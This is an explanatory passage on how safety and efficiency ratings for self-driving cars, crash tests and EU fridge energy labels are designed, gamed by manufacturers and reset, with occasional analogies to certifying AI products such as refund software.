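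Self-driving cars must be as safe as a competent and careful human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, but this standard has no failure rate attached. The law firm Sidley Austin found no quantitative performance requirements in the January draft, according to its *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*. In March, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told members that the rules relied less on strict tests with pass marks than on the three parts above, according to the minutes in UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*.

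The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents American carmakers, objected in comments on the draft standard that nobody can currently measure the level of a competent and careful driver, or show that a car has reached it. Under a proposed clarification in UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, each manufacturer would explain how it applies the phrase, and no method would be treated as better than another. One maker could compare its car with a computer model of an alert driver and another with selected accident records, and both cars could pass without anyone learning which is safer.

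A footnote in the EU rules of 2022 suggests that regulators could consider a rate of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one in 10 million hours, when a manufacturer brings a system to market. Manufacturers may use a different measure if they can justify it. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a system meets this rate would take 30 million hours of operation without a death.

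The footnote's limit is per hour, so it is much stricter per mile for fast vehicles. A shuttle that averages 10 mph would meet it with one death per 100 million miles, about the same rate as American drivers. A car that averages 60 mph would need to cover 600 million miles per death.

The EU rules require makers to derive their test scenarios from the vehicle's operational design domain (ODD) and to compare the vehicle's risk with that of human drivers in comparable situations inside it. A car designed for dry motorways in daylight therefore has to match people driving in those conditions. This removes much of the benefit of choosing an easy domain, at least in the approval process.

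In-service monitoring could eventually produce real failure rates, if regulators and makers agree on what to count. The Alliance complained that the draft's injury threshold, "medical attention", could include someone who gets a bandage from a pharmacy. It also said a minor collision could disable a sensor and leave a car needing a tow. A maker that reported every such case would seem more dangerous than one that interpreted the thresholds narrowly.

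### Comparing two cars

A buyer can't learn much from a car's approval mark. Under Regulation 157, the mark is placed near the car's data plate and has the approving country's number, the regulation number and an approval number. The letters "LC" show that the car can change lanes. The mark doesn't include the speed, the weather or any other part of the ODD.

An advertised speed can also mislead. Regulation 157 distinguishes the top speed a maker declares for the best conditions from the top speed the car sets for current conditions. Two cars advertised at 95 km/h could slow down by different amounts in drizzle, or one could keep driving itself while the other hands control back to the driver.

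A dealer could show which car's approved conditions suit a particular buyer by taking a month of the buyer's trips and calculating how many hours each system would have been available and how often it would have handed back control. This wouldn't show which car is safer. The approval doesn't either, since it only shows that both cars met the standard by whatever method their makers chose.

### What drivers think the systems can do

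Many drivers don't know which level of automation they have. In a 2018 survey for Euro NCAP, the European car safety programme, and two partner organisations, 71% of motorists in seven countries believed they could already buy a car that drives itself.

The systems' names add to the confusion. In 2019 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, published a survey of about 2,000 drivers who saw the names of five Level 2 systems without being told the makers. For Tesla's "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with at most 33% for any other name. Six percent thought they could safely nap while using Autopilot, compared with 3% for the other systems. Most respondents had never used the systems, so their answers reflect what the names suggest rather than how owners behave.

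Owners can also be overconfident. In a 2022 IIHS survey of about 600 regular users, 53% of those with General Motors' Super Cruise said they were comfortable treating their car as self-driving, as did 42% of those with Autopilot and 12% of those with Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. All three systems need constant supervision. Some of the difference between them may come from the kind of people who buy each car.

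The FIA, the international motoring federation, warns in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) that confusion can also make drivers distrust an assistance system, so they may switch it off and lose its benefits. Similarly, a well-chosen operating limit for an AI product can fail if the product's name suggests a wider one. Selling an assistant as an "autonomous accountant", for example, would encourage people to skip the checks that its certificate depends on.

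### Rating the safeguards

IIHS is one of two organisations that rate Level 2 systems on how well they keep drivers involved. It published its first ratings of their safeguards in March 2024. It examined whether each system monitors the driver's eyes and hands, how quickly its warnings escalate, what it does if the driver doesn't respond, and whether it leaves decisions such as lane changes to the driver. It rated 11 of the 14 systems poor, two marginal, one acceptable and none good. The ratings don't measure reductions in crashes, and IIHS said there was little evidence that partial automation prevents them.

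Euro NCAP began grading assisted driving in 2020. It scores how much help the car gives, how well it keeps the driver engaged, and how well it copes in an emergency. To calculate the total, it takes the lower of the first two scores and adds the third:

total = min(assistance, engagement) + emergency backup

Tesla's Model 3 scored 87 for assistance, 36 for engagement and 95 for backup. Its total was therefore 36 + 95 = 131, and it received the second-lowest of four grades, "Moderate". The Mercedes GLE scored 174 and received the top grade. Tesla's engagement score was low partly because Euro NCAP considered the name Autopilot misleading.

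Taking the lower score is a good defence against one kind of gaming. Tesla could not have raised its grade by making the car more capable, because its engagement score limited the total. A rating for AI agents could use the same rule, so that a more capable agent would not get a higher rating until its users could supervise it properly.

### Choosing easier roads

A manufacturer that chooses its own ODD may leave out the conditions in which its car does badly. The Alliance says makers have good reason to define the ODD precisely, because a loose definition means more testing, and it considers this incentive healthy. But a precise ODD is cheapest to test when it is narrow. Drive Pilot's fate suggests that customers limit how narrow a maker can make it, since few will pay for a car that rarely drives itself.

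Advertising is a bigger problem, because the rule that a system must be compared with human drivers on the same kind of road applies only to approval. Suppose human drivers crash once per million miles on motorways and four times per million in cities, and drive equally far on each. Their average is 2.5 crashes per million miles. Now suppose a system works only on motorways and crashes 1.5 times per million miles. That is 50% more often than people on the same roads, but its maker could truthfully advertise 40% fewer crashes than the average driver.

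In one such comparison, for the first quarter of 2024, Tesla reported one crash per 7.63 million miles with Autopilot on and one per 670,000 miles for American drivers in general, a more than elevenfold difference. But people used Autopilot mainly on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile, and Tesla's cars were newer than average. Tesla also counted mainly crashes severe enough to set off airbags or similar restraints, while the national figure included milder ones. Noah Goodall, a transport researcher in Virginia, found that most or all of Autopilot's apparent advantage over Teslas driven without it disappeared after he adjusted for road type and driver age.

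### Robotaxi crash rates

The best evidence on driverless cars comes from Waymo, whose robotaxis operate without anyone at the wheel in several American cities. The company reported that in 96 million miles of driving up to June 2025, its cars had 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 80% fewer crashes with any injury. Waymo's researchers did most of the analysis, but they published their methods in journals. Outsiders can also check the crash counts, because American companies must report robotaxi crashes to the government.

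Waymo adjusts the human crash rates it compares itself with to reflect where its cars drive. It excludes motorway crashes, because its passenger service stayed on ordinary streets during this period. It also gives more weight to crash rates in the parts of each city where its cars drive most. A 2024 study of three counties by Waymo's researchers found that this weighting usually raised the human rate, by 10% to 47% in San Francisco depending on the severity of the crash. Robotaxis work mostly in dense districts, where people crash more often, so a simple county average would have understated Waymo's advantage.

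Another adjustment favours Waymo. Government researchers estimate that police never hear about 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human crash rate to include them. Without this correction, the 80% reduction would be about 71%, which is still too large for an error in the correction to plausibly explain.

The adjustments don't account for Waymo's ability to suspend service in severe weather while people keep driving, or for its cars being newer than most. Deaths are also too rare for a firm conclusion, since at the national rate human drivers would have had only about one fatal crash over that distance.

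The human average also includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so beating it is easier than matching the competent and careful driver in the UN rules. In 2022, Waymo compared its software with a stricter standard, a model of a driver who is always alert and watching the danger. Its researchers simulated 16 situations from real fatal crashes in Arizona, with the software or the model in place of the driver who had to react to someone else's mistake. The model avoided 10 of the crashes and the software avoided 12. The result is encouraging, but a difference of two crashes in 16 is weak evidence that the software is better than a careful driver.

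A crash rate can also miss dangerous behaviour that happens not to injure anyone. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had repeatedly driven past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. The cars hadn't hit any of the children, so these failures added nothing to the injury rate.

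## Crash-test stars

Crash-test stars rate how likely the people inside a car are to be seriously hurt in a severe crash, whereas the crash rates of self-driving cars measure how often something goes wrong on the road. In the United States, NHTSA has tested cars to inform buyers since 1978 under its New Car Assessment Program. The stars only rank cars, so a car with one star is still legal to sell.

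At first NHTSA published the readings from its crash dummies, such as chest acceleration and the force on each thigh. Few buyers could have understood them. After Congress asked for something clearer, the agency introduced star ratings for 1994 models.

### From a dummy to a star

In the frontal test, NHTSA drives a car into a rigid wall at 35 mph with belted dummies in the front seats. It then uses injury risk curves to convert each reading from the dummies into an estimated probability that a real person would be seriously injured. Researchers derived the curves largely from tests on human bodies and, for some neck injuries, on pigs.

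The original stars covered only the head and chest. NHTSA (2004) gives the formula:

P = P(head) + P(chest) − P(head) × P(chest)

The combined injury risk is the chance of at least one of two independent injuries, to the head or the chest. If the curves give 8% for the head and 9% for the chest, the combined risk is about 16%, which earned four stars. For 2011 models, NHTSA added the neck and thighs and narrowed the bands for three and four stars.

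| Stars | Chance of serious injury, 1994 to 2010 models | Chance of serious injury, from 2011 models |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% or less | Below 10% |
| 4 | 11% to 20% | 10% to 15% |
| 3 | 21% to 35% | 15% to 20% |
| 2 | 36% to 45% | 20% to 40% |
| 1 | 46% or more | 40% or more |

The newer curves are in NHTSA's *Consumer Information; New Car Assessment Program* (2008). The next table applies them to invented readings from a driver dummy. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the share of a bell curve below a given point.

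| Reading | Curve | Chance of injury |
|---|---|---|
| Head injury criterion of 250 | Φ((ln 250 − 7.452) / 0.740) | 0.5% |
| Neck index of 0.30 | 1 / (1 + e^(3.227 − 1.969 × 0.30)) | 6.7% |
| Chest pushed in by 25 mm | 1 / (1 + e^(10.546 − 1.568 × 25^0.4612)) | 2.6% |
| Thigh force of 2 kN | 1 / (1 + e^(5.795 − 0.520 × 2)) | 0.9% |

The chance of at least one of these injuries is 10.3%, so the driver's seat gets four stars. If the maker reduced the neck index from 0.30 to 0.27, the chance would fall to 9.9% and the seat would get five stars. A seat with a 14.9% chance of injury also gets four stars, so the maker has much more to gain from lowering the chance from 10.3% to 9.9% than from lowering it from 14.9% to 10.3%.

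The percentages are less exact than they look. The neck-injury curve gives a 3.8% chance of serious injury even with no force on the neck. NHTSA found the same flaw in a curve for chest injuries in side crashes and replaced it. A rating normally depends on a single crash of each kind, so it is an estimate, not a certified bound.

Star ratings are based on the probability of injury in a severe crash and don't account for how likely a driver is to have one. If a driver has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a severe crash each year, cars with injury risks of 10% and 20% per crash give yearly injury risks of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 5,000. Halving the chance of a crash therefore reduces the yearly risk as much as switching from the 20% car to the 10% car.

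### Comparing a car with the average

Since 2011 models, NHTSA has also divided each injury risk by 15%, the average for drivers of 2008 models in the frontal test. The result is a relative risk score. A score of 0.80 means a risk 20% below that baseline, and five stars require a score below 0.67. NHTSA combines the three types of crash into one Vehicle Safety Score:

score = 5/12 × front + 4/12 × side + 3/12 × rollover

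Each crash type's weight is its share of injuries to belted occupants. The front score gives the driver and the passenger equal weight, although cars carry many more drivers than front passengers. General Motors wanted to weight the seats by how often people sit in them. NHTSA refused because carmakers would then have less reason to protect passengers.

An average can hide a weakness, so NHTSA also publishes the separate scores. A car that scores 0.45 in front crashes, 0.35 in side crashes and 1.40 in rollovers gets 0.65 overall, which earns five stars, although its rollover score alone would earn three.

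The frontal test crashes a vehicle into a fixed wall, which is like hitting a vehicle of the same weight. NHTSA's *Frequently Asked Questions* therefore warns buyers to compare frontal stars only between vehicles of the same class and within 250 pounds of each other. If a five-star small car collides with a three-star pickup, the pickup may protect its driver better than the car does.

An AI assessor could calculate relative risk in the same way. If the average refund product made one serious error in 100,000 uses, a product that made one in 1,000,000 would score 0.1.

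### Euro NCAP's points

Euro NCAP, the European programme, awards points instead of estimating a probability. In its original scheme, a car could earn up to 16 points in a frontal crash and 18 in a side crash, and the boundaries between star ratings were at 8, 16, 24 and 32 points. Sliding scales converted dummy readings into points for each part of the body, and inspectors could adjust those points after examining the wreck. If the head, chest, abdomen or pelvis scored zero, Euro NCAP drew a line through one of the car's stars.

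The points measure how closely a carmaker has followed best practice, so nobody can convert them back into a chance of injury. But they let Euro NCAP reward safety features that have no injury curve, and it has since added child protection, pedestrian protection and technology that prevents crashes.

In 2026 Euro NCAP reorganised its rating into four stages: safe driving, crash avoidance, crash protection and post-crash safety. The last includes how easily rescuers can get people out. Each stage is scored out of 100, and a car must reach a minimum score in every stage to get a given number of stars. These minimums prevent the kind of averaging that can hide a poor rollover score in the American system. But five stars now combine very different things, including how well the car monitors its driver, and a buyer can't tell from them how likely an injury is.

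### Whether stars predict injuries

The best-known test of the European stars is by Lie and Tingvall (2002), in *How Do Euro NCAP Results Correlate with Real-Life Injury Risks*. They used Swedish police reports of collisions between two cars from 1994 to 2000. Comparing the two drivers in each collision controls for how violent it was. The relative risk for a group of cars is

(x₁ + x₂) / (x₁ + x₃)

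where x₁ is the number of collisions that killed or severely injured both drivers, x₂ the number that did so only to the driver of the car under study, and x₃ the number that did so only to the other driver. For four-star cars the counts were 20, 11 and 28, which gives 31/48, or 0.65.

| Euro NCAP rating | Collisions | Relative risk | Relative risk after removing the effect of weight |
|---|---|---|---|
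| None | 1,227 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Two stars | 226 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Three stars | 267 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Four stars | 59 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

Lie and Tingvall concluded that cars with three or four stars were about 30% safer than cars with two stars or no rating. Their evidence is convincing for the two groups as a whole, but not for the difference between three stars and four. The 0.65 for four-star cars comes from only 59 collisions, so the true value could plausibly be from about 0.5 to 0.9. The stars also made no difference to minor injuries, which include neck injuries that can last for years.

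A car's weight affected the risk of injury about as much as its star rating. Lie and Tingvall estimated that the risk changes by 7% for every 100 kg, so a difference of 500 kg would change it by a factor of 1.4, roughly the gap between the better and worse ratings.

Later research found larger differences for more serious outcomes. In 2010 Anders Kullgren and colleagues compared five-star with two-star cars in Swedish police and insurance data. Drivers of five-star cars had a 10% lower risk of any injury, a 23% lower risk of a serious or fatal one, and a 68% lower risk of death, with a margin of error of 32 percentage points on the last figure. *The correlation between pedestrian injury severity in real-life crashes and Euro NCAP* examined injuries to pedestrians. Cars with medium pedestrian scores caused 17% to 38% fewer lasting injuries than cars with low scores, depending on severity.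 The reduction appeared only where the speed limit was 50 km/h or lower.

American studies found a similar pattern. Government researchers found that belted drivers of cars that did better in frontal crash tests were up to 30% less likely to die in severe frontal crashes. IIHS, the insurers' institute, found that drivers of cars it rated good in its older frontal test were 46% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars it rated poor. For its original side test, the difference was 70%.

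These studies all check whether better-rated cars do better, but none checks whether people in cars with a predicted 10% injury risk suffer serious injuries in 10% of comparable crashes. A rating can be useful even if it only gets the order right, but an operating limit, such as a cap on refunds, depends on an accurate probability.

Lie and Tingvall point out that makers who care about safety may do well both in tests and on the road, so a high score doesn't prove that designing for the test made a car safer. They also warn that the correlation between test scores and safety on the road may not hold for an individual model.

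### Competing for stars

When Euro NCAP published its first results in February 1997, carmakers attacked its criteria as so severe that no car could ever get four stars. Volvo's S40 got four that July. The Rover 100 had received one star, its sales collapsed, and Rover stopped making it within about a year. Euro NCAP then added a fifth star. No car had earned it by May 2000, but the Renault Laguna did in 2001.

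American scores rose more slowly. Fewer than 30% of the 1979 models that NHTSA tested would have received four or five stars for the driver, compared with 88% of 2003 models and 98% of 2007 models. The driver's average risk of serious injury in the frontal test, calculated with the newer curves, fell from 30% for 1995 models to 15% for 2008 models.

Star ratings can't explain all of the improvement in car safety, because the law made airbags compulsory in new cars during the same period. In 1995 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded only that manufacturers' efforts to do better in the tests had "contributed to improved occupant protection". The Consumer Federation of America's *Celebrating the 40th Anniversary of NHTSA's New Car Assessment Program Uncovers the* (2019) goes further and credits the published results with finally making manufacturers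 compete on safety.

Published results also had visible effects in countries with weak safety rules. In 2014 Global NCAP, a British charity, tested five popular small cars sold in India, and all five got zero stars for adult protection. Volkswagen withdrew the version of its Polo without airbags, and the version with two airbags got four stars. In 2018 Tata's Nexon became the first Indian car to get five stars, but India had introduced compulsory crash tests in 2017. In Mexico, Nissan announced the end of its zero-star Tsuru in 2016, when stricter national rules were also coming.

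The strongest evidence that ratings change cars comes from comparing two sides of the same car, since the law and general progress were the same for both sides.

### The driver's side and the passenger's side

In 2012 IIHS introduced the small-overlap test, which imitates a car hitting a tree or pole with its front corner. The car hits a rigid barrier at 64 km/h with only 25% of its width, on the driver's side (Mueller and Nolan, 2016, *Comparison of vehicle structure and occupant responses in driver- and passenger-side IIHS*). Most of the car's main crash structure misses the barrier. Within four years, 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of those then earned a good rating.

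IIHS then crash-tested the passenger side of seven small SUVs, all of which had good driver-side ratings. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) gives the ratings they would have received for protecting the front passenger.

| Vehicle | Driver's side | Passenger's side |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 Hyundai Tucson | Good | Good |
| 2015 Buick Encore | Good | Acceptable |
| 2015 Honda CR-V | Good | Acceptable |
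| 2015 Mazda CX-5 | Good | Acceptable |
| 2014 Nissan Rogue | Good | Marginal |
| 2014 Subaru Forester | Good | Marginal |
| 2015 Toyota RAV4 | Good | Poor |

In the RAV4, the barrier pushed the structure up to 13 inches further into the cabin on the passenger's side than on the driver's side, and the door opened. In the Rogue, the difference was 10 inches, and the pillar that holds the door hinges tore off. When engineers removed the bumper covers, they saw that the two sides of these cars had different structures. The Forester and the CX-5 looked symmetrical but also did much worse on the passenger's side, probably because their makers had used stronger or thicker metal only on the driver's side.

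Some of the gap has innocent explanations. IIHS chose only cars with good results on one side, so a few were likely to do slightly worse on the other by chance. The steering column and pedals may also brace the driver's side. IIHS thinks normal variation between tests could explain the small differences in the Tucson and the CR-V, but chance is unlikely to explain a difference of 13 inches.

IIHS also crashed the RAV4 and the CR-V on the passenger's side in its older moderate-overlap test, which uses 40% of the car's width, and both would have earned a good rating. Other organisations run that test in countries where people drive on the left, so the American passenger's side is the driver's side there. Only IIHS ran the small-overlap test, and it checked only one side. The RAV4 was strong only on that side in the small-overlap test, but on both sides in the moderate-overlap test, where testers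 might check either.

Whether this counts as gaming is debatable. Drivers were better protected, every car has a driver, and IIHS had encouraged makers to fix that side first if that let them improve more vehicles quickly. But more than 1,600 front passengers died in frontal crashes in 2014, and buyers had no way to know that a good rating covered only the driver's seat.

IIHS began rating the passenger's side in 2017 and made it a requirement for its highest award the next year. Of the first 13 midsize cars it rated, ten earned a good rating and none a poor one. These were different models from the seven SUVs, so the two groups aren't directly comparable. But Toyota's redesigned 2019 RAV4 also earned a good rating.

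A maker of refund software could do the same thing if the assessor tested only questions in English. An assessor can remove this incentive without doubling the number of tests, by choosing the side or the language at random after the maker has finished the design.

Testers also have to prevent simpler tricks. NHTSA buys its test cars from dealers, as an ordinary customer would. In 2008 it rejected a proposal to let makers test their own cars for star ratings, partly because they could run several tests and report only the best result. In 2023 the Japanese carmaker Daihatsu admitted altering door linings on cars for side-impact tests, although those tests were for official approval, not a rating.

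### When nearly every car gets five stars

A rating stops being useful for comparison when almost every product gets a top grade. NHTSA's *The New Car Assessment Program Suggested Approaches for Future Program Enhancements* (2007) reported that about 95% of 2006 models earned four or five stars for driver protection. The compulsory frontal test was also about to rise from 30 to 35 mph, the speed NHTSA used for its star ratings. A car that barely passed at that speed would get about three stars, so the lowest ratings would have gone unused.

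In 2004, NHTSA considered several remedies, including lowering the injury risk allowed for five stars from 10% to 5% and raising the test speed to 40 mph. Crashes that severe involved about 0.4% of front-seat occupants in frontal crashes but accounted for 30% of the deaths. The agency rejected the higher speed because makers might respond with stiffer cars, which are more dangerous to whatever they hit. It chose the extra injury measures and new star bands, and added a pole test and a dummy the size of a small woman. Under the new formula, even a car that met the legal limits with a 20% margin would have an injury risk of about 52% and get one star, which again left the rest of the scale for cars that did better.

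The change took seven years, including a one-year postponement that NHTSA announced in *Consumer Information; New Car Assessment Program (NCAP)* (2008). It also made some cars seem to get worse. The Nissan Versa had four stars in the 2010 tests and two overall in 2011, according to *New NHTSA Safety Ratings Released* (2010). Average ratings fell for the 2011 models, even though those cars on the whole had a lower injury risk than the 15% baseline.

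Star ratings then clustered together again. NHTSA had fixed the baseline so that buyers could compare cars from different years, so newer cars were still rated against the 2008 average. By 2019 the Consumer Federation of America was complaining of "starflation". NHTSA (2013) had listed a new baseline as a possible change, but NHTSA's *5-Star Safety Ratings Program Updates* still included an updated rating system only in the agency's long-term plan. The agency has also been slow to expand what the ratings cover. It called pedestrian ratings premature in 2008 and adopted most of Euro NCAP's method for them only in 2024, in its *New Car Assessment Program Final Decision Notice*.

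When many cars share the top rating, IIHS introduces harder tests. Only one of 20 small SUVs, the Mazda CX-5, earned a good rating in the more severe side test described in IIHS's *Small SUVs struggle in new, tougher side test*. When the institute added a rear passenger to its moderate-overlap test, two of 15 small SUVs earned a good rating and nine, including the CX-5, were rated poor, according to its *New crash test spotlights lagging protection for rear passengers*. Harder tests therefore separate cars that had looked equally safe, but they don't produce a single ranking from best to worst.

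Euro NCAP tightens its requirements every few years and treats old ratings as expired. In 2005 the Fiat Grande Punto got five stars. Fiat was still selling the car in 2017, when Euro NCAP tested it again and gave it zero stars. A buyer comparing two Euro NCAP ratings has to check the year as well as the stars.

When many cars earn five stars, makers also look for another way to stand out. In 2018 Tesla advertised that its Model 3 had the lowest probability of injury of any car NHTSA had tested, a figure it calculated from the test results behind the stars. NHTSA replied in *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration issues statement about New Car Assessment Program's highest rating* that there is no "safest" vehicle among those with five stars. Five-star cars do differ in NHTSA's data, but a comparison that ignores weight can rank them in the wrong order.

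## The European energy label

New fridges in the European Union have carried an energy label since 1995. A letter on the label grades each fridge by how much electricity it uses for its size. The label also gives the yearly consumption in kilowatt-hours (kWh), so researchers can study whether buyers use the number or only the letter. Many models came to earn the top grades, as happened with crash-test stars, but EU law now specifies when regulators must consider a stricter scale.

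### From kilowatt-hours to a letter

A laboratory measures how much electricity a fridge uses per day in a room at 16°C and again at 32°C. It averages the two figures and multiplies by 365. It then compares the result with a standard consumption for that size and type of fridge:

index = 100 × yearly consumption / standard consumption

For a simple one-door fridge without a freezer, the standard consumption is 75 kWh plus 0.12 kWh per litre. Suppose a 300-litre fridge uses 0.20 kWh a day in the cool room and 0.36 in the warm one. The average is 0.28 kWh a day, or 102 kWh a year. Its standard consumption is 75 + 36 = 111 kWh, so its index is 92. The class limits in the table come from the European Commission's *Corrigendum to Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/2016*, and the last column applies them to this fridge.

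| Class | Highest index | Highest consumption for this fridge (kWh a year) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 41 | 46 |
| B | 51 | 57 |
| C | 64 | 71 |
| D | 80 | 89 |
| E | 100 | 111 |
| F | 125 | 139 |
| G | No limit | No limit |

The fridge is in class E. It would have to use about 13 kWh less a year to reach class D, which would save its owner about €4 a year at €0.30 per kWh.

A fridge with a better letter can use more energy than one with a worse letter. A 400-litre fridge has a standard consumption of 123 kWh, so it can use 98 kWh and get a D, while a 300-litre fridge that uses 90 kWh gets an E. If a rating for refund software allowed for the difficulty of the questions, it could mislead buyers in the same way, because a product for disputed bills might earn a better grade than one for simple bills and still make more errors.

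### From A to A+++ and back

The original scale ran from A to G. As fridges became more efficient, the EU added A+ and A++ for them in the early 2000s. By 2010 it had to choose between redrawing the scale and adding more classes at the top. The Commission first proposed classes called A-20%, A-40% and A-60%, then withdrew them. According to *Revising EU energy label*, the EU decided at the last minute to use A+, A++ and A+++ for all products. Consumer and environmental groups criticised the decision, and industry wasn't satisfied either.

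Minimum standards then made the scale misleading. After 2014, manufacturers could no longer sell new fridges rated below A+, so A+ was the worst class available. The label still showed classes A to D, which made an A+ fridge look better than average.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/1369* (2017) restored the A to G scale. Shops began showing the new labels for fridges, washing machines, dishwashers and televisions in March 2021. When the Commission introduces or resets a scale, it must set the limits so that it expects no product to qualify for A at first and most models not to reach A for at least ten years. For products that are improving quickly, class B must also start empty. The Commission must review a scale if it estimates that 30% of units sold are in class A, or 50% in A and B combined, and expects further progress. The review can take up to three years.

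The reset spread fridges over more classes. *The Effect of Energy Efficiency Relabeling on Purchase Decisions* (Böning, Kaiser and colleagues, 2024) followed fridges and freezers at nine online retailers in four countries. Before the reset, about half the models were A++. Afterwards, 511 of 1,117 models were in class F and 34 were in A, B or C.

An AI scale would be hard to design with ten years of room for improvement below class A. If failure rates halved every year, class A would have to require a failure rate about 1,000 times lower than that of the best product on sale when the scale began.

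### How buyers responded

Before the EU adopted the plus signs, *Dynamic Adjustment of Eco‐labeling Schemes and Consumer Choice* (Heinzle and Wüstenhagen, 2012) tested them on German consumers, who made 2,244 choices between televisions. People who saw the A to G scale would pay €133 more for an A than for a B, according to ZEW's *New European Union Energy Label Slows Down Sales of Energy-Saving Appliances*. Those who saw a scale of A+++ to D would pay only €49 more for an A+++ than for an A++. The two groups had only 90 and 97 people, and the plus signs were new to the second group, which may explain part of the difference.

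*Effects of rescaling the EU energy label on household preferences* (Faure, Guetlein and Schleich, 2021) reports a larger experiment on the reset, with 1,099 German households. Participants imagined that their fridge had broken down and chose between replacements. The best fridges were labelled A+++ on the old scale and B on the new one, and the worst were A+ and G.

| Label shown | Extra amount people would pay for the best class over the worst |
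|---|---|
| Old scale | €331 |
| New scale | €564 |
| Both scales | €331 |

Showing the old and new labels together removed the new scale's whole benefit, so Faure and colleagues recommend keeping any changeover short. Their estimate of that benefit is probably too high for real shops, because participants didn't have to pay for the fridge they chose. The experiment also turned every A+++ into a B, while many real A+++ fridges fell to D or E.

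Sales data show a smaller effect. In preliminary results, Böning and colleagues found that the share of purchases in classes F and G fell by about ten percentage points after the reset, with no significant change in the other classes. Buyers seem to have avoided fridges whose new grade looked bad, and few fridges had one that looked very good. The data don't record which label each buyer saw, and Covid lockdowns may have changed who was shopping online.

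In *How Effective are Energy Labels?*, Doganoglu, Grzybowski and Verboven (2025) studied fridge sales in Belgium, France, Germany and Poland from 2019 to 2022. After adjusting for size and features, they found that the average energy consumption of fridges sold fell by 3.3% to 4.2% between March 2021 and the end of 2022. They don't attribute this fall to the label, because technology and the range of models also changed. To isolate the label's effect on buyers, they simulated the new letters on the fridges on sale just before the reset. In the simulation, average consumption fell by 0.7% in France and 2.2% in Germany, with the other two countries in between.

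They also simulated a ban on classes F and G, with makers improving the banned models to class E. In the simulation, the ban cut consumption by 9.6% to 15.5%, several times the saving from the new letters, but raised prices by 6.4% to 9.4%. A minimum standard applies to everyone, so its savings don't depend on buyers acting on a rating. The EU has since tightened its minimum standard, which has barred makers from bringing most fridges with an index above 100 to market since March 2024.

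### Whether people used the letter or the number

Many buyers use the letter instead of the consumption figure printed beside it. The UK government's *Exploring the effect of energy labels on consumer shopping decisions* found that people had trouble understanding kilowatt-hours per year and relied on the letter scale.

The eye-tracking study *Desired and Undesired Effects of Energy Labels* recorded where 117 people in Switzerland looked while choosing among four televisions and four freezers. Everyone could see a table that included each product's energy class and consumption, and half also saw the labels. The labels made people spend more of their time looking at energy information. For televisions, they drew attention to the class letter more than to the consumption figure, but for freezers the difference was too small to rule out chance. People who saw the labels were no more likely to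 choose the product that used the least electricity.

In *Consumer Inattention, Heuristic Thinking and the Role of Energy Labels*, Andor, Gerster and Sommer gave about 5,000 households hypothetical choices. Most participants valued a better energy class more than the electricity it would save.

The Belgian prices that Doganoglu and colleagues estimated fit this pattern. Buyers would pay about €97 more for an E than for an F, which would save €140 of electricity over 15 years. They would pay another €107 for a D over an E, which would save only €21. The extra payment was similar for each letter, although the savings differed by a factor of almost seven. (D fridges may also have had other attractions that the data missed.)

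Faure and colleagues cite a field experiment in Italy by D'Adda and colleagues in which people made nearly optimal choices from the letters alone. The economist Sébastien Houde found that Energy Star, a government mark that a product either has or doesn't have, helped some American fridge buyers pay attention to energy. Others seemed to use it as a reason to ignore the more detailed cost information.

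Converting the number into money seems to help. When the British researchers replaced the kilowatt-hours with a lifetime running cost and the product's average lifespan, hypothetical choices of the more efficient product rose by 5% to 14%. Andor and colleagues found that adding yearly operating costs made people choose more efficient appliances. A label for the refund product could print the expected cost of its errors per 100,000 questions beside its grade.

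### What makers changed

The average new fridge or freezer sold in the EU used 12.4% less electricity in 2014 than in 2010, according to a study that Faure and colleagues cite. Schleich and colleagues compared actual sales with an estimate of sales without the labels and minimum standards that took effect in 2010 and 2011. They concluded that, together, the policies raised the market share of models rated A+ or better by 15 to 38 percentage points in eight countries. This is good evidence that the policies changed what people bought, but it doesn't separate the effect of the labels from that of the minimum standards, which banned worse models.

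Effects at a rating's threshold are easier to attribute to the rating, because makers have little other reason to stop exactly there. Houde found that American fridge models clustered at the Energy Star requirement and that makers charged more for certified models. He estimated that buyers would pay $16 to $75 for the mark.

In 2012, James Sallee and Joel Slemrod found the same pattern in American cars. The "gas guzzler" tax is zero for a car rated at 22.5 miles per gallon and $1,000 for one rated just below that. Fuel-economy labels also round to whole numbers, so 27.5 becomes 28 and 27.4 becomes 27. In both cases, too many cars were rated just above the boundary and too few just below it. Makers can gain a few tenths of a mile per gallon through small changes to tyres, lubricants or bodywork.

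These small gains can be real, so clustering isn't proof of gaming, but it does mean that makers focus their effort on crossing the boundary. European governments that subsidise efficient appliances must generally limit subsidies to the top two classes with a significant number of products, or to higher ones, which makes crossing into an eligible class even more valuable. Subsidies that rose steadily as measured consumption fell would remove the jump in payment at the boundary.

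### Designing for the formula

The mildest form of gaming is to choose features that the formula favours. The older fridge index in *Method for calculating the Energy Efficiency Index* also compared consumption with a standard, and makers could add 50 kWh to the standard if a fridge had a chill compartment of at least 15 litres. A fridge that used 175 kWh a year against a standard of 500 kWh would have an index of 35 and earn A+. Adding a chill compartment without changing consumption would raise the standard to 550 kWh and lower the index to 32, earning A++.

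A chill compartment is useful and takes energy to cool, so an allowance was reasonable. But the allowance was the same for 15 litres as for 50, which encouraged manufacturers to add a small compartment. The current formula accounts for the compartment's volume.

Makers could also exploit the margin that inspectors allow for differences between laboratories. An inspector accepts a fridge whose measured consumption is up to 10% above the declared figure. If the 300-litre fridge used 97 kWh, its maker could declare 88.2 kWh, pass an inspection and get a D rating instead of an E. In 2016 the Commission clarified that only inspectors may use this margin. An assessor who allowed for measurement error when checking an AI maker's claimed failure rate would need the same rule.

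### Tests unlike real use

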